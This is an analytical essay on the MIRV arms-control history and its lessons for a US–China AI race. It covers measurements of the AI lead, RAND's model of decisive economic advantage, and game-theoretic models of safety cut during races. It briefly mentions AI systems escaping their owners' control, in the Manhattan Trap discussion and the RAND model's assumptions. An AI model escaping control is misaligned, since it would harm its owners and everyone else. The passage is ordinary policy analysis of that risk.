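Each country's proposal left it free to do what it most needed. The United States had nearly finished its tests, and under its own proposal it could have stockpiled MIRVs and fitted them to missiles if the treaty collapsed. The Soviet Union had tested none, and under its proposal it could have caught up by testing its own. Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, designed the American offer to satisfy Congress and be rejected by Moscow. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control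 Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), points out that the American offer also required Moscow to dismantle early-warning radars and open its air-defence missiles to inspection. He quotes the Soviet ambassador, who remembered Kissinger joking that it was clever of Moscow to suggest banning something that only the Americans had.

The SALT I agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads. It allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 land-based missiles and the United States 1,054. The White House accepted this because the United States was ahead in warheads, by 5,900 to 3,700 in the White House's own count. An administration briefing paper, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), presented the agreement as a way to interrupt Soviet programmes without affecting American ones such as MIRVs. The United States kept building MIRVs even though a separate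 treaty limited each side to two missile-defence sites, which removed much of the original reason for building them.

Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the American lead in warheads would last as long as the agreement did, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. Smith's agency had forecast in 1969 that large Soviet missiles could carry eight warheads each by 1978. The Soviet Union began testing in summer 1973 and deployed its first eight-warhead missiles in 1974. The table adds up figures for land-based missiles from *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008), which took them from a Soviet official's papers.

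| Year | Soviet land-based missiles with MIRVs | Warheads on those missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10 | 80 |
| 1975 | 86 | 528 |
| 1976 | 204 | 1,268 |
| 1977 | 332 | 2,072 |
| 1978 | 426 | 2,648 |

The whole American land-based force carried about 2,200 warheads. Kissinger's forecast was still correct as worded, because the United States kept its lead in total warheads, many of them on submarines. But the measure he chose left out what American strategists later worried about most, the number of Soviet warheads on large land-based missiles.

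### Trying to buy the lead back

The Nixon administration sought limits as soon as it saw that it was losing its advantage. In spring 1973, Kissinger warned Nixon in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that unlimited Soviet MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. Nixon approved a proposal under which the United States would keep MIRVs on 350 land-based missiles and the Soviet Union would have none. In return, the Soviet Union could keep its larger number of missiles. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev flatly rejected the proposal. Kissinger privately described the American position on MIRVs as "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

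In November 1974, at Vladivostok, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed that each side could put MIRVs on up to 1,320 missiles. The limit was very loose, and even so Ford never turned it into a treaty. The following month Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs, if they could have avoided them.

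Kissinger's regret over the outcome was sincere, but he had known the risks and thought them worth taking. The Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist* notes that the Senate had voted overwhelmingly for the talks to address MIRVs. Krepon adds that Kissinger himself wrote to Nixon in July 1970 about the danger to American missiles once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too.

### How much the lost lead cost

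By the late 1970s many American strategists feared a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet first strike could destroy nearly all American land-based missiles. A common estimate was that 210 Soviet missiles could destroy 90% of them. With ten warheads each, those 210 missiles would carry about two warheads for every American silo.

Podvig found that the window of vulnerability never opened. American intelligence thought the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would land half their warheads within 220 to 280 metres of the target. In Soviet test records, the distance was roughly 350 to 400 metres. By the standard formula, a warhead with a 70% chance of destroying a hardened silo when that distance is 250 metres has only a 41% chance when it is 375 metres. Two warheads per silo would then leave about 340 of 1,000 silos standing instead of 90. Podvig calculates that by 1991 the Soviet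 force had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.

Even a successful strike on the silos would have left the submarines intact. Potter notes that their missiles made up nearly a third of all American long-range missiles and bombers, and carried a larger share of the warheads. He argues that MIRVs on submarines made deterrence more stable, because they increased the number of warheads that would survive an attack. On this evidence, the United States misjudged its declining lead twice. Nixon and Kissinger expected the advantage to last longer than it did, and a few years later many of their critics exaggerated the effects of losing it. The second mistake was also expensive, since fear of the window of vulnerability helped win support for the MX missile, a more accurate submarine missile and President Reagan's missile-defence programme.

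### Could the two countries have banned MIRVs?

Supporters of an early ban point out that it would have been easy to check. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, and a country was unlikely to rely on an untested warhead for its deterrent. Several of Kissinger's own scientific advisers and a presidential advisory committee under John McCloy concluded that the United States could monitor a ban without sending inspectors. But once a country had finished its tests, nobody could tell from outside whether a missile carried one warhead or eight, so the effect of a test ban depended on when it began.

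| When a test ban began | Effect on the balance | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 1968 | Neither side has MIRVs | Good for both |
| Between the end of American tests in 1970 and the first Soviet tests in 1973 | Only the United States has a proven design | Good for the United States, poor for the Soviet Union |
| After Soviet testing | Both have proven designs | Poor for both |

The United States would have gained most in relative terms from a ban in the middle period, when the Soviet Union also had most reason to refuse. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American SALT delegation, said in a National Security Archive interview that a ban was "barely possible" when the talks began and virtually impossible after 1970. But an American negotiator told WGBH that senior Soviet officials had said they believed their government would have accepted a test ban, even though it would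 have left the United States with the only tested design. The delegation had asked permission to add a production ban to the American offer, which might have made the offer acceptable, but Washington had refused.

There are good reasons to doubt Moscow would have agreed. It had rejected an American freeze proposal in 1964 because it was behind, and it put off talks until it was close to parity. Wheeler suspected that the Soviet Union would cheat by testing MIRVs on shorter-range missiles. William Hyland, an aide to Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I and thought it had damaged American security. But he doubted that Nixon could have forced a ban on the Pentagon and then persuaded Moscow to accept it, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016).

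Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, went further and defended the decision itself. He argued that the Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, Congress would not pay for more American ones, and MIRVs were the only affordable response. This is the best argument for what Nixon did, but it is weaker against Smith's proposal, which would have stopped the Soviet missile programme as well.

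Garthoff says that Moscow had not made up its mind, so "we'll never know" whether it would have agreed. That seems the fairest conclusion. The evidence for a missed opportunity comes mostly from the recollections of negotiators, who may overrate what they could have achieved. But the United States would have lost very little by making a serious offer in 1969. If Moscow had refused, Nixon could have gone on testing and would have known more about Soviet intentions.

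### What carries over to AI

The MIRV case is most relevant to AI where it concerns things that governments can count. SALT I limited launchers, which satellites could see, and the competition moved to the warheads inside them. Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Governments can count advanced chips and large data centres in much the same way as launchers. But two identical data centres may run very different systems, so a limit on hardware alone would leave developers free to compete on algorithms.

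AI tests are harder to detect than missile tests over the Pacific, because a company can train and test a model indoors, and satellites will show only that its data centre is using electricity. A ban that has to start before anyone crosses a threshold also needs a threshold that everyone can recognise. The first MIRV flight was a clear one, but it is hard to say what would count as the first test of an AI system, because these systems improve through many versions and their developers often discover new abilities after training.

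The atomic bomb is the closer comparison to AI because its technology also had civilian uses. MIRVs had none, so banning them would have cost no industry anything. The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed sharing and supervising atomic technology in the hope of developing atomic power. But atomic energy was then a government monopoly with almost no customers. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that private companies lead in AI, that it is already widely used across the economy, and that controlling its supply chain would disrupt far more business.

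The problem of who goes first applies to AI almost unchanged. A leading AI developer that agreed to stop would still have its best model and the people who built it, just as the United States would have kept its bomb designs and its MIRV test results. A follower that stopped would have neither, so it would have the same reason the Soviet Union had to see the offer as a way to make the leader's advantage permanent.

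Losing a lead may also matter more in AI than it did in nuclear weapons. Once each superpower could retaliate after any attack, further weapons added little to its security, so the United States could lose both leads and remain safe. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. If no such point exists, a leader in AI has less reason than Truman or Nixon had to expect that it would remain safe after a rival caught up.

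## Whether a lead in AI fades or grows

American officials expected to lose their leads in nuclear weapons and argued mainly about how soon. It isn't certain that rivals will catch up with the leader in AI, because an AI system, unlike a bomb, may help its owner build a better one. People also disagree about how large the present leads in AI are.

### How large the leads are

American companies keep most of their best models closed, so customers can use them but not copy them. Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of at least some models, so anyone with enough hardware can run those models. The gap between closed and open-weight models is therefore a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. *How far behind are open models*, a blog post covering 17 tests, got nearly the same results from July 2024 onwards when it counted only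 Chinese open models instead of all open models.

The research group Epoch AI measures models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. The Next Web (2026) reports well-known figures from Stanford University's yearly AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports others from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence.

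| Comparison | Size of the lead | Other figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best American and Chinese models, by users' votes | 2.7% (March 2026) | 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023 | Stanford, in The Next Web |
| Best American and Chinese models, by Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate | About 3% (after a September 2026 release) | 15% earlier in 2026, 9% in May | China Daily |
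| Chinese models behind American ones, on Epoch's index | 7 months on average since 2023 | Never less than 4 or more than 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed ones, on the same index | 4 months (January to May 2026) | About 3 months in October 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed ones, on cyber tasks | 6–7 months (October 2026) | | Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed ones, on cyber tasks | 4–7 months (for a model released in June 2026) | 6–10 months for earlier models | AISI |
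| Open models behind closed ones, on 17 tests | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones | Smallest in January 2025 | *How far behind are open models* |

Anthropic's claim of "at least several months" fits most of the estimates in the table that are given in months. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told China Daily that the gap is two to three months. In July 2026, the American lead seemed to shrink from months to weeks after new releases by the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). Alibaba owns the newspaper that published the article. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world that month on one index. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released better models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).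 An estimate made just after a follower's release will usually understate the average lead.

Leads between American companies are shorter. In the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, OpenAI had the best model in August 2025, Google in November, OpenAI in December, Google in February 2026 and OpenAI again in March. Some of these changes are too small to mean much. In December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed Google's Gemini 3 Pro by less than half a point, while the uncertainty around each score spans about ten points. But every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, so a country can have a fairly steady lead even when none of its companies does.

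The gap in resources is much larger than the gap in test results. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI outspent them by a wider margin. Larger Chinese companies such as Alibaba can spend far more than these start-ups. Private investment in AI in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times what China disclosed, according to Stanford figures reported by Business Today. Stanford cautions that the comparison probably understates Chinese spending, because much of it comes through the state.

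### Why the measurements disagree

Stanford's 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, from ByteDance, had 1,464. The 39-point gap is 2.7% of the lower rating, but the percentage has no clear meaning because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the gap would drop to 1.6% although no model had changed. A 39-point lead means winning about 56% of votes, which is a more informative way to describe the gap.

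That is a small lead, and it supports Stanford's statement that the gap between the two countries "has effectively closed", at least for the differences that voters notice. But both models can answer many everyday questions well, so votes are probably a poor measure of how they compare on the hardest work. The choice of measure also explains why Stanford reports that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas no Chinese model has ever led on Epoch's index. Percentages from different sources are even harder to compare. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 15% early in 2026 and Stanford put it at 2.7% in March, so they almost certainly measured different things.

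The measured lag also depends on the type of test. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag almost twice as long on tests with private questions as on tests with public ones, and suggests that developers of open models train on public questions, either deliberately or by failing to remove them from the training data. AISI found a similar difference between short and long tasks. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as an American model from February on narrow cyber tasks, but only as well as one from the previous November on longer ones. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Tests can also overstate the lag, because some testers keep their questions private by running Chinese models through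 outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can make a model look worse than it is.

A short lag can also be mistaken for a small gap in performance. Lag is usually the age of the closed model that an open model has just matched. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, when the best closed model already scored 60. Nobody can yet know how long open models will take to reach 60.

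The same lag in time can mean different gaps in ability. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that pace, a leader four months ahead can handle tasks twice as long as the follower can, and one eight months ahead can handle tasks four times as long. If the doubling time fell to two months, a leader four months ahead could handle tasks four times as long, so its advantage in ability could grow even if its lead in time did not.

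Most of these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. While Anthropic was holding back Mythos, for example, its lead was probably larger than public tests showed.

### How followers catch up

Most of the ways a lead shrinks involve copying. When researchers publish a method, rivals can skip the failed experiments that led to it. Even an unexplained success shows others that an approach is worth trying. OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024. According to *How far behind are open models*, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched it on several tests a little over four months later. Employees who change jobs also take unpublished knowledge with them. The United States has long benefited from such moves, but The Next Web cites Stanford's finding that the movement of AI specialists to the country has fallen by 89% since 2017.

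Distillation is quicker, and ABC News reports that the United States has accused Chinese developers of doing it on an "industrial scale". But a developer can only distil a model it has access to, so the leader can slow the copying by restricting access or releasing its models later. Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model, even if it was never released, but still needs chips to run it and expertise to improve it. When a developer publishes weights, any follower can use them as a starting point.

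Training also gets cheaper as methods and chips improve, so a follower can spend less to reach a level that the leader reached earlier. Epoch AI describes DeepSeek's R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. It also finds that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the best models from a year earlier or less.

Except for theft of unreleased work, these methods bring a follower to a level the leader has already passed. They can shorten the follower's lag without putting it ahead. To overtake the leader, a follower has to make its own discoveries, which takes computing power for experiments. A country good at copying might therefore stay a few months behind for years.

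### How leaders pull away

More computing power lets a leader run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers. China's own chips may eventually narrow its gap in computing power with the West. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that these chips' specifications are catching up, but their software is unreliable and poorly documented. It predicts that, for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them.

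A better model can extend its developer's lead by attracting customers whose payments buy more chips. Cheap open models weaken this effect. China Daily reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was recently the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's ranking is a poor guide to total use because it excludes what customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it shows that a company can win users without having the best model.

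The strongest reason to expect a lead to grow is that AI can speed up AI research, which is also the reasoning behind the dominance doctrine. The effect would be weaker if followers could soon use equally good AI research assistants, or if the research depended mainly on slow and expensive experiments.

### RAND's model

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models how these forces interact. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening and that no feasible policy lets the follower close in time to matter. The definition is about resources, so a country could have such an advantage without using it to coerce anyone.

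The model has a leading bloc and a following one, with four gaps between them:

- technology (x), meaning how good each side's AI systems are
- deployment (z), meaning how much work those systems do in the economy
- hardware (h), meaning the chips, data centres and energy available to run them
- capital (k), meaning other productive assets, such as factories

Each gap is a logarithm, so an x of 0.5 means the leader's technology is about 1.65 times as good. The gap in income per person is 0.3 × k + 0.7 × (x + z). This formula assumes that AI can replace human workers in any task.

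When hardware is plentiful and capital adjusts quickly, technology and deployment alone decide whether the leader pulls away. After any initial head start has ended, their yearly rates of change are

change in x = λx × x + β × z

change in z = ρ × x + λz × z

Here λx and λz show what each gap does by itself. A negative value means that it shrinks, as rivals copy technology or adopt AI more widely. β measures how much the leader learns from using its systems, and ρ how much better technology increases their use. Both gaps close only if

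λx + λz < 0 and λx × λz > β × ρ

The second condition means that the two gaps must shrink fast enough to outweigh how much each enlarges the other. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so that their product is 0.04 and either gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing else affected it. The table shows what happens to a leader that starts 10% ahead in both technology and deployment.

| β and ρ | β × ρ | Lead after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
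|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 each | 0.01 | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| 0.2 each | 0.04 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 each | 0.81 | 21% | 118% | About 23 times the follower's level |

With feedbacks of 0.1, the lead fades slowly, and with feedbacks of 0.9, it grows explosively. Sytsma uses the larger numbers to illustrate a "development flywheel", in which wide use improves the technology, which in turn widens use. A leader can pull away even when rivals copy its technology and AI never speeds up its own development. If AI does speed up its own development enough to make λx positive, the second condition fails however small β and ρ are, and the lead grows.

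The equations also allow a lead to hold steady. Suppose there is no feedback, but the leader has a bigger research budget that adds 0.1 to x every year. If the gap still decays at 0.2, it settles at 0.5, and the leader stays 65% ahead as long as it keeps outspending the follower. This may be the best description of the American lead over China since 2023, because Chinese models have remained several months behind while American companies have spent far more. Sytsma's simulations make the head start temporary, so they do not test a permanent advantage like this.

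A shortage of chips would seem to help the follower, since it stops the leader from using its systems more widely. In the model it can also protect the leader, because the richer bloc can afford more chips. Let μ be the strength of the link from higher income to more hardware, and λh the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself. With fast capital, the lead can then grow if

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

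If β is 0.5 and both λs are −0.2, μ has to exceed about 0.057. Sytsma assumes μ is between 0.003 and 0.1, which corresponds to spending 0.3% to 10% of national income on AI infrastructure each year. The example would therefore require spending nearly 6%, while worldwide spending on cloud computing in late 2025 was about 0.4% of world output. By these numbers, chip purchases alone would probably not make a lead permanent unless countries spent far more on AI than they do now, or learned much more from using it.

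Slow investment in other capital delays the growth of the income gap but cannot stop the underlying gap in technology from widening.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then faded, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. The main measure of dominance was whether the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio.

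| Head start | Runs in which the gap closed, fast / slow capital | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, fast / slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

A longer head start made extreme dominance more common but hardly changed the share of runs in which the gap closed, because the feedback determined whether the lead lasted. The length of the head start affected how far ahead the leader was when the feedback took over. In the remaining runs the gap was widening slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's, so it would be misleading to count these runs as wins for the leader.

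The headline result, that roughly half the runs ended in extreme dominance, depends heavily on the range chosen for λx. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5% of runs had a positive value, which guarantees a widening gap. Of the 2,024 runs that ended in extreme dominance (a 100-fold gap), 1,942 had a positive λx. That is about 78% of all runs with a positive value, compared with between 5% and 6% of the others. More than half of the runs with a negative value ended with the gap closing.

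Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave a positive λx only a one-in-ten chance would put the probability of extreme dominance at about 13%. The simulations cannot show whether one in ten is more reasonable than six in ten. Sytsma derives the upper limit of 0.50 from other researchers' estimate that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma also assumes that half of that progress matters for the wider quality of technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the upper limit would be about 0.2. Sytsma acknowledges that these ranges are speculative and presents the results as possible outcomes, not as a forecast.

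### When the follower can still respond

In the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, Sytsma also tested what would have happened if the follower had tried to stop the leader once the leader's income was five times the follower's. Under "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and makes its hardware harder to expand. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower uses measures such as technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's systems out of other markets.

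| Follower's response at a five-fold gap | Extreme dominance avoided when λx is positive | Avoided otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

The response often works against a lead that depends on deployment and investment, but it usually fails once AI is driving its own improvement. Acting earlier helps most when λx is positive. Strong denial then prevents extreme dominance in about a quarter of cases if it starts early, compared with 12% if it starts at a five-fold gap. The figures in the last column come from only about 80 runs, so they are less precise than they look.

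*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter article with the same title as the report, gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years when λx is positive and 14.5 years otherwise. Some runs with positive λx take only three years. The article concludes that early, weak action works better than late, strong action, but the evidence is mixed. When λx is negative, strong denial works about equally well across the earlier starting points, and at a five-fold gap it is three times as successful as weak denial. A follower that cannot tell which kind of lead it faces still has good reason to act early, since delay does it the most harm in the cases that are hardest to reverse.

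The follower uses these simulated measures to try to hold back the leader, so they do not test American export controls, which the leader uses to try to hold back the follower.

The model leaves out some things that would help the follower. It has only two blocs and no alliances or trade in goods and services, so nobody can join the follower to balance against the leader. Its equations are also linear, which lets gaps grow without limit. In reality, a follower has more to copy when it is far behind, and Sytsma notes that it might then catch up faster, which would keep the gap large but finite. The assumption that AI can replace all human work affects how fast the lead shows up in incomes more than whether the lead grows.

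The model also assumes that AI systems do what their owners want, so it does not address the objection that a leader might lose control of them. It measures income, and a country with far more income than its rival might still be unable to disarm that rival.

### Whose window closes

The motive for early force that Fearon described belongs to the leader if its lead is fading and to the follower if the lead is growing. A follower that expects to fall further behind has reason to attack, sabotage or demand limits soon, and it is now the leader's promises of future moderation that nobody can enforce. The leader can wait, but it also has less need of rules as insurance against losing its place.

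The evidence so far does not settle whether the United States' lead over China will fade or grow. China's lag has stayed between 4 and 14 months since 2023, which is evidence against the lead already growing rapidly. But most of that record comes from before AI systems did much AI research, so it is weak evidence of what will happen once they do. Recent measurements also differ, with AISI finding that open models were catching up on cyber tasks and Epoch's general index showing them falling slightly further behind.

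Each government could therefore find evidence that its relative position is getting worse. American officials who look at Arena scores could conclude that their lead is nearly gone. Chinese officials who compare Huawei's expected output of computing power with Nvidia's could conclude that their country is falling behind. If both drew those conclusions, both would feel pressure to act early, although at least one would be wrong about who was gaining overall.

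## What a shrinking lead does to caution: models of the AI race

A government or company under pressure to act early may test its next system less and release it sooner, rather than attack anyone. Several researchers have modelled how this decision changes as a rival catches up, using games in which each side chooses its best response to what it expects the other to do. They disagree about whether a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one, and whether the prospect of a worse catastrophe would make anyone slow down.

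### Speed bought with safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A safe success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

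Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a margin m. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − m, where s is the leader's safety level. Winning that way is worth almost s − m to it, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The runner-up therefore overtakes if

s − m > s × (1 − e), or more simply s > m/e

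The leader can take every precaution and still stay ahead if its margin, m, is at least e. With a smaller margin, it has to keep its safety level at or below m/e to stay ahead.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a margin of 0.4, the leader keeps a safety level of 0.5. If the leader tried to keep 0.7, the runner-up could win with a safety level of just under 0.3. Winning at that level would be worth just under 0.3 to the runner-up, compared with 0.14 if the leader won.

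| Leader's margin | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.8 | Chance of disaster if enmity is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 50% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

In this model, a lead gives the leader room to take safety precautions. A large lead can shrink somewhat without making the leader less careful, but below a certain point any further loss reduces its precautions. Less enmity between competitors lets the leader take more precautions with the same lead.

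Disaster is certain in the bottom row because, in the model, the smallest cut in precautions wins a tied race and no team can choose to wait, so that result shouldn't be taken literally.

### Knowing who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about their positions. The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

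| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know its position in the race gains little by cutting precautions. In a race between two such teams, a team that gives up a tenth of all precautions raises its chance of winning by only five percentage points, and the extra risk of disaster cancels the gain. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut precautions, since it will probably lose otherwise. When two teams know they are nearly level, each also knows that a small cut could decide the race.

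Knowing the size of its lead can also make a leader more cautious. In the two-team example, the margin is at least 1 in a quarter of races, and a leader that knows this takes every precaution. The general pattern also has an exception. When enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, taking risks matters more than skill, and the chance of disaster is 78% if teams know only their own capability but 67% if they know everyone's. The chance is still lowest, at 50%, if teams know no one's capability, including their own.

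Extra teams are dangerous partly because they shrink the leader's margin. The average gap between the best two teams in the table is 0.67 when there are two teams and 0.33 when there are five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. They are more hesitant about secrecy, because it can make trust harder to build. AI developers could hardly go back to not knowing where they stand anyway, since public test scores show each of them roughly how its released models compare with the others.

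### A laggard with a chance

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that a competitor that is far behind may gamble, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it simply loses. In the 2022 model, two states learn about a technology over time, partly by luck. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better and can run more safely. A state that learns enough can deploy without any risk, which gives both a reason to wait. A state's utility is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses. A disaster gives both states −1, which is always worse than losing.

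In an example with figures close to one of the paper's own, a state has a 14% chance of ending the race each time it deploys a weak version of the technology. A state that understands this version well has a 13% chance of winning and a 1% chance of disaster. A laggard that has only just learned to build it has a 3% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster. The laggard refuses those odds if enmity is 0.5 but accepts them if enmity is 0.9, because it will probably lose otherwise and losing is then nearly as bad for it as a disaster.

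Suppose also that each state has a 1% chance per period of learning more, and that the leader could deploy a stronger version with a 25% chance of ending the race, including an 11% chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.9, a race that starts with one state behind ends in disaster about 41% of the time, compared with about 7% if the two start level. If enmity is 0.5, the race ends in disaster about 7% of the time in both cases.

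A shrinking lead can make a race safer, because a laggard that catches up no longer needs to cut corners on safety to win. The most dangerous laggard is close enough to win by cutting corners but too far behind to expect to win otherwise. A laggard with no real chance of winning gives up. Stafford and colleagues add that a leader facing a reckless laggard may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

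The two models give different results for ties because evenly matched rivals in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can wait, or use the version they understand, and still have an even chance of winning. Which model fits AI better depends on what a developer loses by holding a system back for a few months. American companies have overtaken one another for the top place within weeks, so a company can easily lose the lead through a short delay. But none has been ruined by a few weeks in second place, which suggests that enmity, in the models' sense, has so far been low.

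Safer technology does not always make the race safer. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful versions when each deployment carries a risk of disaster below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard holds back, and above 20% the leader can wait too. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make disaster more likely overall, because neither state would hold back any longer. A leader that wants a rival to hold back may have to offer something other than safer technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) examines deals in which the leader shares other discoveries.

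### One payoff table, two sets of beliefs

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) reduces the race to two identical countries choosing at the same time between a normal pace and an accelerated one. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the other has a chance x, below 50%, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected harm from a dangerous AGI.

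Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 25%. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 75%, which is worth 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2 to it. The table shows one country's payoffs under two beliefs about c.

| | Rival keeps normal pace, c = 1 | Rival accelerates, c = 1 | Rival keeps normal pace, c = 3 | Rival accelerates, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep normal pace | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
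| Accelerate | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

If c is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both end up with 5 when they could have had 6, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, a country that expects its rival to keep the normal pace does best by doing the same, so mutual restraint can last. In general, racing is the best choice regardless of the rival if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

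The value of winning matters as much as the danger. If c stays at 1 but second place is worth 7 instead of 2, accelerating alone gains only 0.75, and restraint becomes stable again.

Even when c is 3, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too. It should hold back only if it is more than 67% sure that its rival will also hold back. If c is 10, being 20% sure is enough. Fear of disaster lowers the trust a country needs in its rival to hold back, but no value of c makes that trust unnecessary, because both countries suffer the harm once either accelerates.

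Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who thinks the prize is large enough to justify a race should also think that c is large. They start from the racers' premise that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any army. A rival that believed this might risk a war to stop the project. A system that escaped control would threaten its owner as much as anyone else, and one that stayed under control might make whoever ran it too powerful for a democracy to restrain. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race.

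This is a good reply to someone who counts the prize and ignores the danger, but it does not establish how large either is. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. In the example above, if a government put the chance at 1%, restraint would become stable only if the government thought losing control was 20 times as bad as winning is good. The danger of war could raise c enough to change the government's mind, and careful engineering would do little to reduce that danger.

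The danger of an attack also depends on the size of the lead. A leader that pulls further ahead is less likely to be overtaken, but it gives its rival more reason to use force, because the rival will think it can still win only if the race is close.

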